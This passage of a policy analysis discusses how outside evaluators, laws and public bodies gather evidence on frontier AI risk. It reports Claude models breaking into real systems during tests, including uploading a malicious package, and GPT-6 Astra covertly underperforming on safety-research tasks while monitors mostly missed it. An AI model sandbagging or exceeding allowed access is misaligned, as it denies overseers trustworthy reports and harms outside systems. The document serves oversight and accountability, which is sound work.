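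Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

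An outsider could roughly repeat the calculation for released models, but not for unreleased models or with the internal training data. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than the usual appeal to trade secrets, since a recipe for faster AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

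The visit also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a confidential version, which Brinsa describes. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

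The public sentence was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader would have pictured something well short of two and wouldn't have known that the company thought it might already have passed two. This is a mild case of *selective disclosure*, which means reporting only the part of the truth that favours the reporter. The difference also had some practical importance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

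### The terms of access

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who gets access inside an AI company under an agreement with it. The terms of such agreements have become more generous fairly quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and removed nothing.

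Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI gives each of them access for a particular subject:

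| Assessor | Subject | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
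| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Redactions; most of the findings are for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which the model is rewarded for good results.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for an embedded assessment. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, provides the computers and decides any request for more access. It sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text. It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

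Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

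Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors. But he argued that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic on employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. That seems fair, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it could still make the models safer.

Assessors with broad access have a large advantage over those limited to a single subject, because they are more likely to come across data they didn't know to ask for. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 could only request data they already knew about. Yet the broader arrangement has so far produced the more heavily redacted report. OpenAI's assessments have barely started, so nobody knows how it will use its own right to request redactions.

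Delays in publication are harder to compare. METR published its Anthropic assessment a week after the work ended. OpenAI can ask its assessors to wait before publishing, and its protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay of a few months would matter more for a model than for a drug, because the drug stays the same, while the model may by then have helped to build its successor.

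Most of these agreements let the assessor disclose the limits on its work. METR could report that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refuses, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are valuable because readers can draw conclusions from a gap only if somebody points it out. But readers still have to guess whether the company was hiding a danger or protecting a trade secret.

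METR is funded by donations and reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. It therefore doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs their permission for inside access. The rapporteur on Meta's election research used the phrase "independence by permission", which fits all these arrangements.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should produce new evidence rather than start by checking the companies' claims, most of which she considers too vague to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. In her view, METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts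 AI models, came fairly close to this standard, but METR's Anthropic assessment ten weeks later didn't, because of the redactions.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets if they describe, as far as they can, what they removed and why. They also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is the closest the law comes to covering the unreleased models that METR studied.

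Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The definition is narrow: it covers certain events that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A case where a model breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may well fall outside it. The public can't read the individual reports, only an anonymised annual summary that starts in 2027.

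New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Both laws make it riskier for developers to say nothing, but they let developers choose most of their own tests and don't give outside researchers a right to the underlying data.

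Much less is public about what the federal government learns. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result licensing in practice.

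In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests officials run, how much they rely on the developers' own results, or what finding would hold up a release. They also can't tell whether officials have excellent independent evidence or are only reading the developer's system card a month before it is published. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test for weapons knowledge could help someone who wants the weapon, but keeping the general procedure secret is harder to justify.

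### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture AI policy in the United States. Nine named information management, which roughly means controlling what policymakers get to know, while 15 named agenda-setting and 13 named advocacy.

These numbers show what worried the people interviewed. An expert who didn't mention information management may have thought it unimportant, or may have spent the hour on other topics. Even if all 17 had named it, we still wouldn't know how often it works.

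Birhane and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in press coverage and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. This count could be too high, because several articles may describe the same event and journalists write about a lobbying scandal more readily than about a meeting where an official ignored a company's advice. It could instead be too low, because one-sided briefings supplied quietly rarely make the news. The total also depends on which 100 articles the researchers read.

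Neither study set out to test whether officials would have made a particular decision differently with other facts. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the studies identify ways capture might happen and suggest where to look for it, but they can't show how far it has gone. The companies' sponsorship of public forums on AI agents presents the same problem, because nobody has tested what effect a different briefing would have had.

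### When developers publish bad news

AI developers sometimes publish unflattering facts about their own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic faulted the models as well as the setup, judging that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

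OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) was at least as awkward for the company. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 percent of the graded items on a coding task presented as capabilities research, but about 10 percent on a matched task presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

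OpenAI's report is probably the better evidence of candour. Anthropic had a reason to speak first, because the owners of a system that Claude had entered might have found the traces themselves. Outsiders could in principle have run OpenAI's comparison on the released model, but they were less likely to think of it because they hadn't seen the episodes that made OpenAI's staff suspicious. Companies may also publish such reports for less noble reasons, such as wanting to look responsible or fearing that employees will talk.

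These reports show that developers publish some findings that hurt them, but not how many they withhold. A company that has published five damaging findings may have had five or fifty. Turner's group could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA held a list of every trial, but no comparable list exists of the tests that AI developers run on their models.

A little evidence comes from cases where outsiders saw material that the public didn't. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about the redactions, but METR could judge only the material it was shown. When METR and Redwood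 Research staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, they found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had found some in Anthropic's system that spring. The companies may not have known about those weaknesses before outsiders found them, in which case they weren't withholding them.

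## What independent fact-finding for AI would require

METR and Redwood Research were able to attack OpenAI's monitoring system because OpenAI let them. A public body that couldn't rely on an invitation would need six things, each of them missing in at least one of the earlier cases:

1. a register of models and of the tests that developers run on them, including tests with unfavourable results;
2. a legal power to demand documents and logs;
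3. the ability to test unreleased models on its own computers;
4. data gathered outside the companies;
5. the right to publish without a developer's veto;
6. staff who can turn findings into briefings for legislators and citizens' panels.

### What each capacity would add

An AI developer would enter each important test in a register before running it, as drug companies do with trials, and add the result afterwards. Without a register, a developer can run versions of a test until one gives a reassuring result, then truthfully publish only that one. Suppose a model can help someone build a weapon, and each version of a test has a 30 percent chance of missing this. If the developer runs ten independent versions, there is a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one will miss the danger. An official with access to the register would see that about seven of the ten had found it.

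Developers test their models constantly, so a register of every test would overwhelm officials. The register could cover only the tests that a developer relies on when it decides to release a model or use it internally, plus any other tests it ran on the same risk. It should also record later changes to the model. Otherwise officials could assume, as readers of the Facebook study did, that a result still applies to a system the company has since changed.

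A power to demand documents would have helped the EPA when Chesapeake and Range were setting terms for access to their wells. For AI, the most useful records are probably logs of what agents have done inside a company, along with staff discussions of worrying tests. The power is weaker if officials don't know what exists, as the TWA investigators found with Boeing's study of fuel vapour. The register would help officials learn what to request, and so would a safe way for employees to report what they know.

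A public body that ran a model on its own computers could keep its test questions secret and reuse them. A developer that sees the questions may end up training its next model on them, even by accident. The public body could also be sure that nobody had changed the model partway through testing. But it would need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Developers guard these more closely than almost anything else.

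Outside data provides a check on all of this, as the Nielsen panel did for Facebook's figures. Possible sources include employer surveys, controlled trials, reports from the victims of incidents, and volunteers who share their conversations with chatbots. Some of this work can't wait. For example, a health service that wants to know in 2029 whether AI has made its doctors worse at diagnosis has to test them before they depend on it.

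The developer would have no veto over what the public body publishes. The body would hear the developer's reasons for secrecy and then decide for itself what to leave out, a choice METR didn't have at Anthropic.

Good findings also have to reach people in a form they can use. The FDA's statisticians made a strong case against aducanumab, but it ended up in an appendix. Briefing staff would summarise the findings, note what remains unknown, and answer legislators' questions. They could also write an alternative briefing for a company-sponsored citizens' panel, so that the organisers could test whether the panel's usual briefing was slanted.

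### Who has these capacities in late 2026

Governments can turn to five main public sources. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the UN's scientific panel on AI both review other people's research.

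| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of models and tests | No | No | In part: it can demand developers' files | No | No |
| Power to demand documents | No | No general power | Yes, with fines | No | No |
| Tests of unreleased models | Yes, if developers agree | If developers agree, on secret terms | A power to demand access, but its reach is disputed | No | No |
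| Data from outside the companies | Some, from its own research and grants | Some, from its parent agency's test data | Complaints and whistleblowers' reports | Other people's research | Other people's research |
| Publication without a developer's veto | Publishes research, but relies on developers' goodwill | Has stopped publishing | Yes, but must protect business secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Briefings | For governments | Informal reports to the White House | Mainly for its own enforcement | For governments | For governments |

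The two reviews can publish freely partly because they hold little confidential information. They are useful to a legislator who has no time to read hundreds of papers, but a review can't include a test that nobody published.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Office has much the strongest powers on paper, and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

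1. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission requests the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is following the Act, under SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).
3. If that isn't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the AI Board of member states first.
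4. The Commission tells the developer what access to give and by when. Its staff or outside experts then run the tests.
5. If the Commission plans a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for the fourth step. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Replies to its findings must be succinct and within a set length, a limit that American agencies don't put on companies' comments.

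It is less clear whether these powers reach a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel pointed out that the Act is written as a product law, centred on the moment a product goes on the market, and that applying the Office's powers to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. This uncertainty matters because several of the past summer's break-ins happened during tests.

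On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

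The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had first reviewed the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of one of these break-ins, at Hugging Face, from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Soares noted that Brussels has admitted OpenAI didn't file a required report on an earlier incident, in May. A duty to report is of limited use if the regulator has no other way to discover incidents.

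### Britain's access and America's silence

The UK's AI Security Institute has a good deal of access to AI models but no right to it, nearly the reverse of the AI Office's position. It tests leading models before release and employs more than 100 technical staff. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that its tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. They judge the institute highly effective but warn that it depends on developers' goodwill and that its access has been under threat.

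An institute that relies on developers to invite it back has a reason to be tactful. There is no sign that the UK institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of a statutory power to get access to models, of independent verification of safety claims and of mandatory incident reporting. A legal right of access would help even if the institute never used it, because developers would no longer be doing it a favour by granting access.

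The US centre has no general power to demand evidence. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now runs it as well. Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

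NIST has built one useful tool for independent fact-finding. In July it announced a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds, so developers can't tune their models to the questions (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But the platform covers only selected areas, and it is of little help to the public if the results aren't published.

Congress might establish the centre in law. A House committee has advanced a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost a developer about $91 million, enough to discourage it from ignoring a request.

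### Money and staff

The UK institute has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. ABC News put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. That is about half of one percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, according to a letter to congressional budget leaders, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times the US centre's annual budget, though these may cover several years.

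The administration has proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, mainly to speed up American AI and its adoption abroad, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year.

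OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the US centre's whole $10 million would pay for the AI used by about 17 OpenAI researchers. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because running its own models costs OpenAI less than list price and a government tester may get them free. A tester also doesn't need to match a developer's spending, just as the FDA doesn't need to spend as much as the drug companies. But a centre with so little money will find it hard to run large experiments of its own.

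Brussels is short of staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received a request for information. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. If half of the unit's staff did only similar studies for 44 weeks a year, they could finish about 29, roughly enough to cover six questions at each of five developers once a year.

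The true number is probably lower, since METR had experienced staff and a willing host, whereas a developer that expects a fine will bring in lawyers. But many questions need less work than METR's, and the Commission can hire outside experts, much as the NTSB borrows companies' engineers. Benifei told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office has the legal tools it needs but should get more money, expertise and political backing.

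A government that can't afford all six capacities could start with the register and the power to demand documents. Both need some staff and a law, but not a computing centre, and they would show which expensive tests were worth repeating.

### Auditors that developers hire

Illinois makes the companies pay for their own checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days,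 according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

The law firm Cooley (2026) called this a significant change from letting companies report on their own compliance. It is, but the audit is fairly narrow in scope. If a developer commits in its safety framework to a certain test of whether its AI system can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and acted on the result. The test could still be too easy to pass, like the lenient one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

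Penalties are also small. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay at most 0.01 percent of it for a first violation. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. Bad publicity from a critical audit might worry a developer more than the fine.

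The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a financial interest in pleasing the developer even if it is banned from owning shares. Suppose an auditor charges $4 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years. A harsh report that loses the contract costs it $40 million in fees, while a mild one may cost it nothing unless something goes badly wrong.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence about this problem. It describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a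 common fund, and had some of the readings taken again. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Still, Illinois could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat part of a few audits each year without warning.

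Another proposal is to license auditors. The state could then require technical skill and remove auditors who pass everyone. But licences also keep out competitors. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) cites the credit rating agencies, which lobbied for an official designation that few rivals could get, and whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were also paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and the designation didn't remove that conflict of interest. Licensing is most useful when the body that grants the licence also checks the auditor's work.

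Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require no licence for evaluators. The government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). In a young field, a licensing board might exclude a good small evaluator that a bigger one would like to keep out, and requiring proof in court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But together, these provisions would leave the government with no way to disqualify a lenient evaluator and a heavy burden of proof if it disagreed with one.

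Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it isn't clear what would happen to Illinois's audits.

The EU avoids the problem of the paying client by having the Commission appoint its own experts. When the Commission judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. This rule can count against the outside groups that know most about frontier models, because they have often just worked inside a developer under a contract. But the Commission only has to consider such contracts, so it can still decide that an expert's knowledge is worth the risk.

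### Would better disclosure be enough?

Some would argue that independent fact-finding is unnecessary if developers publish more, and the argument has merit. Developers know their models best, several have published embarrassing findings, and anyone can test a released model and expose an exaggeration. A law that punishes false statements is also much cheaper than a government laboratory. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported.

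Disclosure plus outside testing may well be enough to establish what released models can do. They work much less well for internal models, agents' logs and tests that a developer never mentioned. A regulator's suspicion can push a developer to disclose facts only if the regulator knows that the developer has them, and regulators often don't know. A developer could also satisfy a stricter disclosure law with thousands of accurate pages that nobody has time to read.

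In Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), Sha Sajadieh of Stanford's AI Index said that developers no longer report the number of parameters or the size of the training data for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Some of this secrecy is commercial and unrelated to safety, but it shows that developers disclose less when they have a reason to, and a model that turned out to be dangerous would give them a stronger reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

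### Secrets, skills and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about giving their model weights to a government laboratory. The laboratory would be one more place to steal them from, and a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. If each site had a 1 percent chance of theft each year, a second site would roughly double the risk, and copies in ten countries would raise it to about 10 percent.

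A public body could reduce this danger by testing on the developer's premises with logging switched off, as the EU's rules allow, and by asking for weights only when other methods are insufficient. It would then be somewhat less certain of its results than if it used its own machines. The security argument is much weaker for test results and internal reports. Officials already keep drug companies' trade secrets, and the EU requires its outside experts to protect confidential material.

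Finding people to do the work is harder. Governments pay less than AI companies, and a regulator without experts has to rely on the companies to explain their own evidence. Britain's experience suggests that a government can still attract experts. Between them, the chief scientist and research director of its AI institute have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the institute's chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team.

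Recruits from industry may bring its assumptions or hope to go back. von Knebel reports mixed evidence from other fields. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tough regulators, but commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Waiting periods before officials can join industry would reduce the temptation to favor it, but would also make recruitment harder. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in civil society as well as in government, which would at least give officials an alternative to industry jobs when they leave.

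Delay is a fair objection to any rule that holds back a release until the testers finish. METR's study took eleven weeks, and a company's competitors may release several models in that time. Testers could start before training ends and work to a fixed deadline. They could also put their slower work into things that change less from one model to the next, such as how a developer monitors its agents and whether it acts on what it finds, since a late report on those would still be useful.

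Developers may also face the same questions in several countries. Ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If these bodies shared results, everyone would save time, and developers would not have to give their weights to all of them. But some repetition is worthwhile. The Health Effects Institute's re-analysis persuaded people because a separate team had done it, and two institutes that use the same software and questions will probably miss the same things.

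### Political control

A state body that is independent of AI companies can still depend on politicians. Critics of the US centre's new ties to the White House feared that officials could alter its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders can't judge whether anyone has altered a finding if the centre publishes nothing.

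The British and European bodies have milder versions of the same weakness. The UK institute sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which wants Europe to build more AI as well as to regulate it. Low public trust is a further problem in the United States, where only about 31 percent of people trust their government to regulate AI, according to Sajadieh.

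A legal duty to publish within a fixed time would help more than a promise of independence, because a missing report would be obvious. A fixed term for the director and a budget set several years ahead would also help more than a promise. But none of these would have saved the Office of Technology Assessment from a Congress determined to close it. Several bodies with different funders would be harder to silence. A nonprofit such as METR could keep publishing while a government centre was under pressure, provided the law gave it access so that it didn't have to ask a developer.
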